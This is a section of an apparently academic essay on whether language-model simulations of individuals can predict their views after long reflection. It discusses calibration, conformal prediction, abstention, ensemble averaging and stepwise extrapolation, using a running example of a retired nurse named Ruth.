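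Jang and colleagues switched reasoning off for their simulated citizens, and Wali and Tayyab's main test allowed the models only a bare number, so the models might have done better with time to think. However, half of the 12 models tested in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) were reasoning models. Across 341 people who saw what others believed about political claims, simulated and real changes of belief were only weakly correlated. These were small or mid-sized open models given profiles with little detail, so the result doesn't settle what the strongest current systems could do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in eight models, which agreed only slightly with people about whether a single argument had changed their minds.

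The Korean comparison is also limited because the organizers released individual answers only from the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could compare group percentages but not calculate fidelity. Their agents also read only a few sentences from each side, while the real panel had study materials and a three-day session with experts. Both polls concerned politics and policy, where new facts can settle much of the disagreement. They provide little evidence about how people revise a basic moral commitment and none about the effects of ten years of reflection.

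Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) came closest to a test with fuller profiles in *DEBATE*. They recorded 2,788 Americans discussing controversial topics in groups of four, and gave each simulated participant the real person's initial opinion and written reasons. The simulated groups still agreed too readily. One real participant began by calling the mainstream news biased and owned by billionaires, and still thought so in the last round. Before further training, a small model playing that person moved to the opposite end of the scale. After training on real discussions, the model kept the person's view, and its groups converged about as little as real ones. The training also helped on topics it hadn't covered, which suggests that training can correct some of the excessive agreement. The model still made errors in predicting how individuals' opinions changed.

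We know of no published study that builds simulations of people from long interviews and tests whether they change their minds as the same people do after a deliberative poll. Such a study could interview 300 people before the poll and simulate each person four times: from demographic facts, from those facts plus the person's present view, from the full interview, and from somebody else's interview. If the full interview predicted changes of mind no better than demographic facts plus the present view, longer interviews would be unlikely to solve the problem. If it predicted them much better, thin profiles would explain a good part of the failures so far.

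The scoring would need care, because people who start with unusual views tend to end with them. A simulator can therefore predict endpoints quite well without predicting any change. To allow for this, let s be the correlation between simulated and real endpoints, p the correlation between starting views and real endpoints, and c the correlation between starting views and simulated endpoints. The correlation that remains after accounting for the starting view is

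(s − p × c) / √((1 − p²)(1 − c²)).

Suppose s is 0.5 and p is 0.6. If the simulator stays close to people's starting views, so that c is 0.8, the remaining correlation is only 0.04. Its fidelity of 0.5 would look respectable even though almost all of it came from repeating those starting views. If c were 0.5 instead, the remaining correlation would be 0.29, and the simulator would be predicting, to some extent, who changes their mind.

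## Relying on calibrated uncertainty

A simulator that predicts people's conclusions badly does harm only if someone relies on its predictions. One can therefore reply to the argument from declining fidelity by accepting all three premises and having the simulator give a range instead of a single answer. Close to the interview, the range would be narrow. For Ruth's reflective endpoint on chickens, it might run from 17 to 83, which nobody would mistake for her considered view. A user could then hedge, wait or ask someone who knows her. Fidelity would still decline, but every answer would show it, so users wouldn't need to know the half-life to protect themselves.

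This works only if the ranges are honest, and the usual test of that is calibration.

### How to check calibration

A simulator is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it calls 80 per cent likely are correct. For an answer on a scale, someone has to decide what counts as correct. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) counts an answer as correct if it falls within a fixed distance of the human one, such as 10 points out of 100. Ranges are simpler to check. A researcher with real answers from 200 people asks the simulator for a 90 per cent range for each person and counts how many ranges contain the real answer. The count should be about 180, though chance could put it anywhere from 172 to 188.

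*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) describes two common scores for yes-or-no answers, and lower is better for both. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence, weighted by group size. If a simulator is 80 per cent confident in 100 answers and gets 60 right, and 60 per cent confident in another 100 and gets 50 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1 and the error is 0.15. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

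Finlay and colleagues use both expected calibration error and the Brier score because a simulator can do well on the first without being able to tell people apart. If 70 per cent of people would answer yes, and the simulator gives everyone a 70 per cent probability of yes, its expected calibration error is zero. Its Brier score is 0.21, whereas perfect predictions would score 0.

So a simulator with no fidelity at all can be perfectly calibrated. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they tried to correct language models' confidence in rating texts for qualities such as politeness. Two standard corrections often cut the calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but largely by moving every confidence score towards the average success rate. The corrected scores were accurate on the whole but were little help in identifying which ratings to trust.

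### How much the range can narrow

Let σ be the standard deviation of people's real endpoints. As in Gaussian process regression, a fidelity of r leaves a variance of (1 − r²)σ² unexplained. The width of an honest range is proportional to the square root of what is left, so

width for this person / width for a stranger = √(1 − r²).

This assumes that answers follow a bell curve and that real answers rise steadily with simulated ones.

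Suppose endpoints on the chicken question average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. The 90 per cent range for a stranger is then 17 to 83. In the running example, fidelity is 0.075 at rung 6. If Ruth's simulated answer is 30 points above the simulated average, and simulated answers vary as much as real ones, the best estimate of her endpoint is only about 2 points above the real average. Her 90 per cent range is 19 to 85, less than a quarter of a point narrower than the stranger's.

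| Fidelity at rung 6 | Range narrower than a stranger's by | Half-life needed if r0 = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.3% | 2 rungs |
| 0.2 | 2% | 3.8 rungs |
| 0.3 | 5% | 6 rungs |
| 0.44 | 10% | 13 rungs |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23 rungs |
| 0.6 | 20% | No decline at all |

For the range to be 10 per cent narrower, 1 − r² must be 0.81, so r must be about 0.44. If fidelity starts at 0.6, it stays that high for six rungs only if the half-life is at least about 13 rungs, more than twice the length of the scale. The rough estimates from published survey data were 1.4 rungs or less. The 10 per cent threshold is arbitrary but lenient. If the range narrows by less than that, the reply avoids misleading the user but tells them almost nothing about this particular person.

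Personnel selection and orthodontics faced this problem long before language models. *Employment Psychology*, a textbook, points out that predictions have nearly as much error with a correlation of 0.30 as with one of 0.10. *Correlation and prediction* (1993), an orthodontics paper, recommends judging a correlation by the percentage by which it reduces error, called the index of forecasting efficiency, instead of by its square. A fidelity of 0.6 narrows the range of a prediction by 20 per cent, but it sounds better when described as explaining 36 per cent of the variation.

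The width of the range does understate how useful the simulator is in one respect, because a range can move without narrowing, and it moves furthest for unusual people. With a fidelity of 0.3, Ruth's 30-point deviation would put the centre of her range at 59. The probability that she ends above 50 would then be 68 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent for a stranger, which could change a close decision. With a fidelity of 0.075, the probability is 54 per cent.

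### Whether language models give honest ranges

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, none newer than 2025, and found them 88 per cent confident on average and right 79 per cent of the time. One of the tests is a fair analogy to simulating a person from thin data. The model is given someone's sex and current age, predicts the age at which they will die, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Nobody could predict this precisely, so a good answer consists mostly of admitting uncertainty. For the hardest version, within one year, the models put the probability at 34.2 per cent when the true figure was 9.6 per cent.

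The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated. Across the whole lifespan test, their average confidence was 53.5 per cent and their actual chance of being right was 54.2 per cent. They too became more overconfident as the questions got harder, though far less than the others did. This is a problem for the reply, since the reflective endpoint is the hardest question on the scale.

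Models did worse when asked for ranges. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions about populations, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models' 95 per cent ranges contained the true figure 9 to 44 per cent of the time. More reasoning effort widened the ranges without improving calibration. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that, on moral dilemmas, models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT families gave near-even verdicts much less often than people did, and were overconfident even where they disagreed with the human consensus.

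Some of this depends on how the user asks. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows why running the simulated Ruth fifty times and treating the spread of her answers as the range fails. A model told to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78 per cent of calls. On a question with a 70:30 split, it gave one answer almost every time, yet described the split correctly when asked for it directly. Agreement across the fifty runs may therefore reflect only the model's tendency to repeat its most likely answer.

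Asking for the whole distribution at once works better. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a large survey on 84 policy questions and found that this method reduced overconfidence. The model's accuracy could also be estimated in advance from the question and the demographic group. For individuals, *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a system in which the language model only picks out evidence about someone's personality, and a separate statistical rule determines how far each piece should move the estimate. Its developers report clearly better calibration, but in one test accuracy barely improved, with the average error falling from 0.268 to 0.265.

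### Guarantees that stop where the answers stop

Conformal prediction can correct miscalibrated ranges without changing the model. Suppose a researcher has real and simulated answers for 200 people at rung 4. She sorts the errors by size, from smallest to largest, and takes the 181st. If it is 35 points, she gives each new person a range of 35 points either side of the simulated answer. Provided that nothing sets the new person apart from the first 200, their error is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined list. The chance that it is no larger than 35 points is therefore at least 181/201, or 90 per cent. The guarantee holds even for a very inaccurate simulator, but its ranges will be very wide.

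Hobor and colleagues applied this method to their overconfident models and brought most of them close to their stated 95 per cent coverage. They used some questions to adjust the ranges and tested them on others from the same datasets. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) applies the method to simulated opinion polls about data centres, again by comparing simulations with real survey answers.

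The condition that nothing sets the new case apart is called exchangeability, and a question at rung 6 does not meet it. The list contains errors about what people thought after a weekend. However much data from rung 4 we add, an error about what Ruth would think after ideal reflection need not resemble any of them.

Much smaller changes can break the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models fixed and varied only the settings for running them, such as the amount of randomness. Ranges of possible answers that were reliable under one setting could be much less reliable under another. Anyone using a calibrated simulator would therefore have to recalibrate it after changing the settings, and presumably after a model update.

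We also can't tell how bad the damage is just from knowing that conditions have changed. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks into the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage, the share of cases in which the stated set contains the truth, fell by less than 1 per cent on the least affected task and by more than 70 per cent on the worst. Standard detectors registered the change in all eight, but their readings hardly correlated with the size of the drop. So we can be sure that rung 6 is far from the interview without knowing whether it resembles the mildly affected tasks or the badly affected ones.

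Some methods have had real success with unfamiliar questions. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used further training and a standard correction to cut a small model's average calibration error under changed conditions from 0.289 to 0.087, though error on new subject areas remained several times higher than on familiar ones. Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, which also improved calibration on two sets of questions unlike those used in training. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026) corrects simulated survey answers to a question that no real person has answered yet. Its best method improved on the uncorrected simulations in every setting tested, but the correction still requires the simulations to carry some information about the people.

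Rung 6 has no correct answers, so the most relevant success is a calibration method that doesn't need them. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, had models answer each question twice and trained a confidence estimate on whether the two answers agreed. When they applied it to other languages and subjects, the average calibration error was 0.11, compared with 0.24 when the models stated their own confidence. But the questions were in mathematics, science and trivia, where a model that keeps giving the same answer is usually right. Zollo and colleagues warn that their method will fail where a model is consistently wrong, as a simulator with a strong prior about ethics could be. Consistency was a poor guide to preferences when Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*,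 asked nine models where various travellers would want to fly. Each model's answers soon settled on particular destinations, but those destinations differed between models.

### A range around the wrong centre

Prior bias damages calibration the most, because a wide range hides it. Suppose the simulator bases everyone's range on an average of 70 after ideal reflection, but the real average is 50. With a standard deviation of 20, its 90 per cent ranges contain the real endpoint 74 per cent of the time, or 36 per cent if the real average is 30. If reflection also brought people's conclusions closer together, reducing the standard deviation to 2, and the simulator correctly allowed for this, its ranges would be about 7 points wide and nearly all of them would miss the real endpoint.

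*A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) shows the same thing in ordinary statistics. One of its models used only a survey and did not correct for bias in who had answered. Its ranges were narrow and contained the true turnout at most 6 per cent of the time. A fuller model added aggregate data and corrected for that bias, and its 90 per cent ranges contained the true turnout about 90 per cent of the time. At rung 6 there is no second source to correct with. The models that Hobor and colleagues tested had a similar problem on American health statistics, where their median estimate was 18 per cent and the true median was 40 per cent.

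A user could widen the range to allow for a bias of unknown size. Say the user thinks the simulator's average could easily be 20 points out in either direction, and treats that as another standard deviation of 20. Combining the two standard deviations gives √(20² + 20²), or about 28 points, and the 90 per cent range around 50 now runs from about 3 to 97. The 13-rung threshold also disappears. Even if fidelity stayed at 0.6 to the endpoint, Ruth's range would be only 9 per cent narrower than a stranger's, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the average, and interviewing Ruth can't reduce it. A range that allows for this bias therefore covers almost the entire scale at rung 6.

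### When the simulator should decline to answer

If the range that reflects the simulator's actual uncertainty covers nearly the whole scale, the simulator might as well decline to answer. Developers have to build this in deliberately because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains, a scoring rule that treats a wrong answer and no answer alike rewards guessing. A simulator that declines every question avoids mistakes but is useless. It has to decline selectively, which requires its confidence to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

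On trivia questions this can work, and both that paper and Zollo and colleagues report higher accuracy on the answers their methods kept. It is less dependable for judgments about people. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study, three of the six models were more confident when they were wrong about an author's age. If those models had sent only their doubtful answers to a human reviewer, the reviewer would have tended to see the correct answers and miss the errors. Saeed and colleagues found that, on the two hardest sets of questions, 30 to 60 per cent of their smallest model's answers were wrong even among the 5 per cent in which it was most confident. When they required an error rate below 5 per cent, their system declined nearly every unfamiliar question.

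The decision to decline at rung 6 should therefore rest on fidelity measured at lower rungs, not on how confident the simulated Ruth sounds. If the fidelity extrapolated from those rungs is below 0.44, the simulator could decline to say anything about Ruth in particular and instead give the range for people in general, labelled as such. If there is also no good evidence about prior bias, it should withhold that range too.

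A simulator can sometimes ask for the information it lacks. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) studies how to identify the missing facts about someone that a particular choice depends on, using questions such as "Would you marry me?" If a simulator detected that Ruth's answer depends on whether she thinks we owe more to those in our care, it could ask her.

A user also needs to know whose uncertainty an answer expresses. "Ruth would still be undecided after ten years of study" is a conclusion about Ruth, while "I can't tell" is a statement about the simulator. Models confuse the two or express neither, so each needs its own option in the prompt. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), people answered "I don't know" to 24 per cent of questions about science news, while simulated readers never did until the prompt offered that option, and then chose it 39 per cent of the time.

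Leaving out uncertain answers can distort the results when the user is simulating a group. Wang and colleagues had a small OpenAI model rate sentences from Federal Reserve minutes by how strongly they favoured tight monetary policy, and compared the ratings with inflation. The relationship was 0.086 with human ratings and 0.048 with all the model's ratings, but fell to 0.026 when they kept only the ratings the model was most confident about. A charity that polled simulated beneficiaries and dropped the uncertain answers might likewise be left mainly with people who fit the patterns the model has learned.

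### What a wide answer is still good for

Some decisions are the same across almost the whole range of possible endpoints. Suppose Ruth can buy eggs from better-kept hens for a little more money, and this is worth doing if a chicken's suffering counts for at least 10. With an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, there is a 2 per cent chance that her endpoint is below 10. Allowing for the unknown bias raises the chance to 8 per cent, but she should still buy the eggs, and the same advice would suit nearly anyone.

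Other decisions depend on where in the range her endpoint falls, and a wide range is a reason to keep those decisions reversible. Ruth is thinking of putting her savings into an irrevocable trust for farm animals. Suppose this would do 100 units of good if her endpoint is above 50 and none if it is below, in which case the money should have gone to the hospice. If the probability that it is above 50 is 54 per cent, the trust has an expected value of 54 units. She could instead name the charity in a will and amend it later. If the delay reduces the value by a tenth, the will does 90 units of good if she picks the right cause in the end, so a 60 per cent chance of doing so is enough to match the trust. A calibrated probability of 95 per cent would have favoured the trust, but no simulator at rung 6 can give a calibrated probability that high on a question that divides people.

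Keeping a decision open is useful only if someone will know more later. Ruth can keep reading and thinking, and a family deciding about treatment may find a letter or reach an old friend. The charity's founder will not reflect further, so waiting helps his trustees only if they expect new evidence about him or would rather leave the choice to their successors.

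## Combining many simulations

Even if one simulation is weak evidence of Ruth's reflective endpoint, fifty might be stronger evidence. A user could run her reflection many times, with several companies' models and differently worded prompts, and average the answers. The average of many people's guesses often beats most of the individual guesses, because some people guess too high and others too low. If the simulated Ruths reached very different conclusions, the user would also know not to rely on any one of them. Both benefits depend on the simulations making different mistakes.

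### What each kind of ensemble can cancel

Repeated samples of one model differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. Averaging them removes that randomness and leaves the answer the model tends to give for Ruth, including any error in it. The samples may not vary much anyway. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as a motto for a social media page. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

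Averaging over varied prompts can cancel the effects of arbitrary choices in presentation, such as whether the interview comes before or after the question. These effects can be large, as with the one-line reminder in the Korean experiments. But the order in which Ruth reads her two texts would affect the real Ruth too, so the user should average the results for each reading order separately.

Combining models from different developers can cancel the quirks of one company's training. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more independent information than a new prompt did.

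Combining simulations cannot supply facts missing from the interview, because every simulator reads the same interview. In the survey data that Ahn and colleagues analysed, even a regression trained on other people's real answers had a correlation only about a quarter higher than a single simulation's, so the data show no sign that better use of the same records would have doubled fidelity.

### How much averaging gains

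Suppose each of n simulators has fidelity r, and any two of them correlate at c across people. That is, c measures how far two simulators agree about who is stricter or more lenient than average. Put each simulator's deviations on a scale where their standard deviation is 1. The average of the n simulators then has the same covariance with the real deviations as a single simulator has, namely r. Its variance is smaller, at (1 + (n − 1)c)/n, because the differences between simulators partly cancel. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives

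fidelity of the average = r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c)).

As n grows, this rises towards a limit of r/√c. The table shows the gain for three values of c. The last column gives the half-life an unlimited ensemble would need to make Ruth's range 10 per cent narrower than a stranger's at rung 6, if fidelity starts at 0.6. A single simulation would need a half-life of 13 rungs for the same narrowing.

| Correlation c | Gain from 3 simulators | Gain from 10 | Greatest possible gain | Half-life needed |
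|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 37% | 64% | 83% | 4.5 rungs |
| 0.6 | 17% | 25% | 29% | 7.2 rungs |
| 0.9 | 4% | 5% | 5% | 11 rungs |

When c is 0.6, ten simulators already achieve most of the possible gain. Even a million would improve fidelity only as much as moving the question 0.37 of a half-life closer to the interview. In the running example, where the half-life is two rungs, that is about three quarters of a rung. Fidelity at the endpoint rises from 0.075 to 0.097, which leaves Ruth's range less than 1 per cent narrower than a stranger's.

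The quantity under the square root is the effective number of independent simulations. It would have to be about 34 to raise fidelity from 0.075 to 0.44, the level needed to narrow the range by 10 per cent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated the same quantity for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent, whereas nine models with independent errors would have reached about 94 per cent.

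Averaging also makes the simulated people more alike. With c at 0.6, the standard deviation of the averaged answers falls towards 77 per cent of the original. This doesn't weaken correlations, and it usually reduces the error for one person, but it misrepresents the variation within a group. Simulated answers are often too uniform even before averaging. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a workplace survey as real Lithuanian employees. Across the questions, a simulated employee's answers had an average standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a real employee. Averaging different models' answers to each question would narrow that spread further.

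### Biases that survive averaging

Averaging can reduce prior bias only if some models are biased upwards and others downwards. If three simulators overestimate the average weight of a chicken's suffering by 10, 15 and 20 points, the average of their answers is 15 points too high.

In a real example from forecasting, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three developers' models for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, so their average would be about 11 points too high. Spiro also reports that the models' errors correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but this correlation is not a suitable value for c in the formula. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). Because the same outcome is subtracted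 from each model's forecast, the errors would correlate strongly even if the forecasts had little in common.

On moral questions, combining models seems to help a little. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum to compare the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers that did. The gap averaged 25 percentage points for the best single models and 22 for a panel of models, so some of the models' biases cancelled. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the panel's gap was about 30 points, and even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time they were asked, usually "acceptable". Ruth's question about chickens is more like those divisive dilemmas than the easy ones.

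The models' own views seem to overlap, which may be why a panel doesn't help more. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) put five ethical questions to 39 models, now several generations old, in 161 rounds with different sets of permitted answers. Most models came out close to neutral on all five. A more detailed comparison of the seven most consistent models found a shared core but also variation, since any two fell into the same moral type in 24 to 48 per cent of repeated classifications.

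In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found more specific common ground among newer models. They gave eight models from six developers a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four. On a longer survey about human nature, knowledge and morality, the models agreed on about half the positions. If models carry such views into their simulations, combining simulations of Ruth from all eight might still produce a gloomier view of the world than hers.

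Part of this bias may come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the first questionnaire to one model before and after that training. Its four scores were within or close to the human range before, and three of them were significantly lower after. This is a single pair of models, but it suggests that an ensemble might gain more from adding a model without assistant training than from adding a seventh company's chatbot.

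### Whether agreement rises with distance

The table assumes that c is the same on every rung. There is a reason to expect it to *fall* as the question moves away from the interview, which would favour ensembles. Two good simulators agree partly because both are right about the person, and this source of agreement disappears as fidelity falls. If e is the correlation between the parts of their deviations that have nothing to do with the truth, then

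c = r² + (1 − r²)e.

At rung 0, with r and c both at 0.6, e is 0.375. If e stayed at that value up to rung 6, c would fall to about 0.38. A large ensemble would then have a fidelity of 0.12 instead of 0.097, and the half-life needed to narrow the range by 10 per cent would be about 5.6 rungs.

But e may rise as the evidence about Ruth runs out. Shared assumptions about how *types* of people develop can cause this. If every model assumes that ten years of study turn nurses into defenders of animals and farmers into defenders of farming, the models will agree about who ends up strict and who lenient, whether or not they are right. The average answer that models give for everybody cannot raise e, because subtracting the averages removes it.

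Philosophers provide a test of such assumptions because they have already spent years studying. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, had seven models simulate 277 professional philosophers and found much less disagreement among the simulated philosophers than among the real ones, partly because the models gave specialists in the same field very similar views. A simulator told that Ruth has studied ethics for ten years might likewise give her the views it gives other ethicists.

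Kohli's results also point towards a rise. The nine models were worth 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, but 2.2 on the full set, so their errors were more alike when harder items were included. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, while changes in wording or randomness hardly affected it. Simulated reflection involves a great deal of step-by-step reasoning. Better models may not help. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

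These tasks have little to do with simulating a particular person, so we can't use them to estimate c at rung 6. But c compares simulations with one another, so a researcher can measure it there without real answers. She can simulate the reflective endpoints of 200 people with each model, subtract each model's average and correlate the results. Repeating this on every rung shows whether c rises or falls with distance.

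She should correlate the numbers rather than judge by how similar the explanations sound. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 per cent of response pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. They conclude that much of the sameness Jiang and colleagues measured comes from answering the same request, though some remains after allowing for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, so varying the prompts may help more than the results on error correlation suggest.

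### Why the simulations should not talk to one another

Letting the simulated Ruths discuss the question and settle on a joint answer, as a human panel might, can make them agree without making any of them more faithful. In the formula, c moves towards 1 while r stays the same, so the gain from averaging disappears, along with the disagreement that would have served as a warning.

Models in conversation tend to keep to a narrow range of ideas. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk without a set topic for up to 1,000 rounds. The copies kept using new words, but their meaning stayed close to where it had begun, and human discussions on matched topics ranged more widely. Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including other prompts, more participants and a mixture of model families, and none reliably broadened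 the conversation. Extreme randomness settings made the problem worse. In one model, the vocabulary grew 36-fold while the range of meaning shrank to almost nothing.

The outcome of a conversation may also depend on the model. Lopez-Sola and colleagues let pairs of identical models talk for 60 messages and found that this shifted the models' worldviews. Several drifted into an abstract spiritual contentment that other researchers had already seen in Claude models. If a simulated Ruth ended up in that state after a long talk with her copies, few people who know her would take it for her considered view.

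Mixing models sometimes helps. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that replacing copies of one model with three different models raised diversity by 15 to 34 per cent in groups generating ideas under a leader, but not in groups of equals. The paper attributes the increase to the models' different priors. Different priors also make separate simulations worth comparing, and a user can compare them without having the models talk to each other.

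Keeping the simulations apart prevents them from increasing each other's agreement, but it can't remove what they already share. Kong and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in a single model that kept responding to its own output. If the specification calls for discussion, each simulated Ruth should have her own discussion partners and never see another simulated Ruth's answers.

### What disagreement can reveal

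Models sometimes fail in different directions. For example, GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile to their opponents, while Gemini's became less hostile. A user with only one of those models would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Disagreement between simulations can show how poor they are even at rung 6, where nobody has a real answer. In the formula for c, r² cannot exceed c unless e is negative, which would mean that the simulators' errors systematically offset each other. Without such offsetting, two equally faithful simulators that correlate at only 0.04 across 200 people cannot have a fidelity above 0.2. If one model's simulated people average 70 on the chicken question after ideal reflection and another's average 30, at least one of the models has a prior bias of 20 points or more.

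Agreement doesn't give the same reassurance, because c can be high at any fidelity, including zero. In Kohli's study, a panel of nine models was right 90.9 per cent of the time when all nine agreed and 63.1 per cent when they didn't. But the unanimous answers were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong on only about 0.02 per cent of the unanimous items. The models in that study also had the answers in front of them, while the interview may not contain Ruth's.

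For the same reason, a user should not treat the spread of the simulations as a range for the real person. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of 20 and c is 0.9, different simulators' answers for Ruth will typically have a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 − 0.9), or about 6 points, around their common value. A 90 per cent range based on that spread would extend only about 10 points either side of the average. At rung 6 in the running example, the range should extend 33 points either side, even if there is no prior bias.

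Agreement among the simulations is evidence about Ruth only if the answer changes when somebody else's interview replaces hers. The table gives invented endpoints on the chicken question for three developers' models, first with Ruth's interview and then with a farmer's.

| Outcome | Ruth | Farmer | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models agree, and the interview matters | 68, 70, 72 | 38, 40, 42 | The models may have understood Ruth, or they may share a stereotype |
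| The models agree, and the interview makes no difference | 59, 60, 61 | 59, 60, 62 | The answer comes from a shared prior or from an argument that persuades every simulated person |
| The models disagree, and the interview matters | 35, 55, 80 | 60, 30, 45 | The models draw different conclusions from the same interview |
| The models disagree, and the interview makes no difference | 30, 50, 75 | 31, 50, 74 | Each model is giving its own prior |

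Stereotypes about nurses and farmers could produce the apparent success in the top row. A better comparison is another retired hospice nurse whose interview shows a different way of thinking. If all three models put both nurses at 70, their answers reflect the job. If they separate the nurses in the same way, the user has some reason to think the answers reflect something about Ruth herself, though the strength of that evidence still depends on the fidelity measured on lower rungs.

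When the interview doesn't change the models' answers, the user has learned about the models and can stop treating those answers as forecasts about Ruth. If the models all answer 60, that might still be a fair estimate for people in general, but the user would need separate evidence that the models' shared prior is accurate. If they answer 30, 50 and 75, they can't all be right even about people in general, because at least one must be more than 20 points from the true average.

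The third row shows the most useful kind of disagreement, because the user can look for its source. Suppose the model that gives 35 interprets Ruth's hospice stories as loyalty to the patients in her care, while the one that gives 80 interprets them as concern about anyone's pain. The interview doesn't show which interpretation is right, and a fourth model would only add another guess. The user can ask Ruth whether she would have done as much for a stranger on another ward, then give her reply to all three models and see whether their answers move closer together.

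## Extrapolating in small steps

Ranges and ensembles both still require the simulator to predict the end of Ruth's reflection directly from her interview. A user could instead ask what Ruth would think after one week of reading and discussion, add that simulated week to her file, and ask what the Ruth described in the updated file would think a week later. Ten years would take about 520 such steps. Yudkowsky similarly counted a wish as closer to the person if firm steps led to it. Researchers can also check this kind of one-week prediction against real people's reflection, even though nobody can check the whole chain.

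Such a test measures how well the simulator predicts a week that starts from a real view. But from the second week on, each week in the chain starts from a view the simulator produced. Nobody consults the real Ruth after the interview, and letting her correct the chain along the way would be a different method.

### When steps beat a single jump

Suppose the fidelity of a chain is the product of what its steps keep, so that two steps that each keep 90 per cent together keep 81 per cent. Whether this beats a jump depends on the shape of the decline. With steady halving it makes no difference. A jump over a distance d keeps 2^(−d/H) of the initial fidelity, and k steps of length d/k keep

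(2^(−d/(kH)))^k = 2^(−d/H).

In the running example, one jump over six rungs divides fidelity by 8. Six one-rung steps each divide it by 1.41, for the same total factor of 8.

Steps seem to help if fidelity falls slowly at first and steeply later. An example is the curve exp(−(d/ℓ)²), where ℓ is the distance at which 37 per cent of the fidelity remains. On this curve, k steps keep

exp(−(d/ℓ)²/k).

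At d = 3ℓ, fidelity is 0.0001 after one jump and 0.37 after nine steps. But each step probably also loses some fidelity regardless of its length, because the simulator has to put Ruth's view into words and then interpret those words a week later. The last column of the table includes an assumed loss of 5 per cent per step for this.

| Steps | Fidelity kept at 3ℓ, no cost | Fidelity kept at 3ℓ, 5% cost per step |
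|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.005 |

The best number of steps is (d/ℓ)/√c, where c is −ln(0.95), or 0.051. Here that is about 13. With the best number of steps, the remaining fidelity is exp(−2(d/ℓ)√c), which halves each time d grows by 1.5ℓ. The fixed loss per step therefore makes fidelity halve steadily with distance again, although the 0.26 that remains here is still far better than 0.0001.

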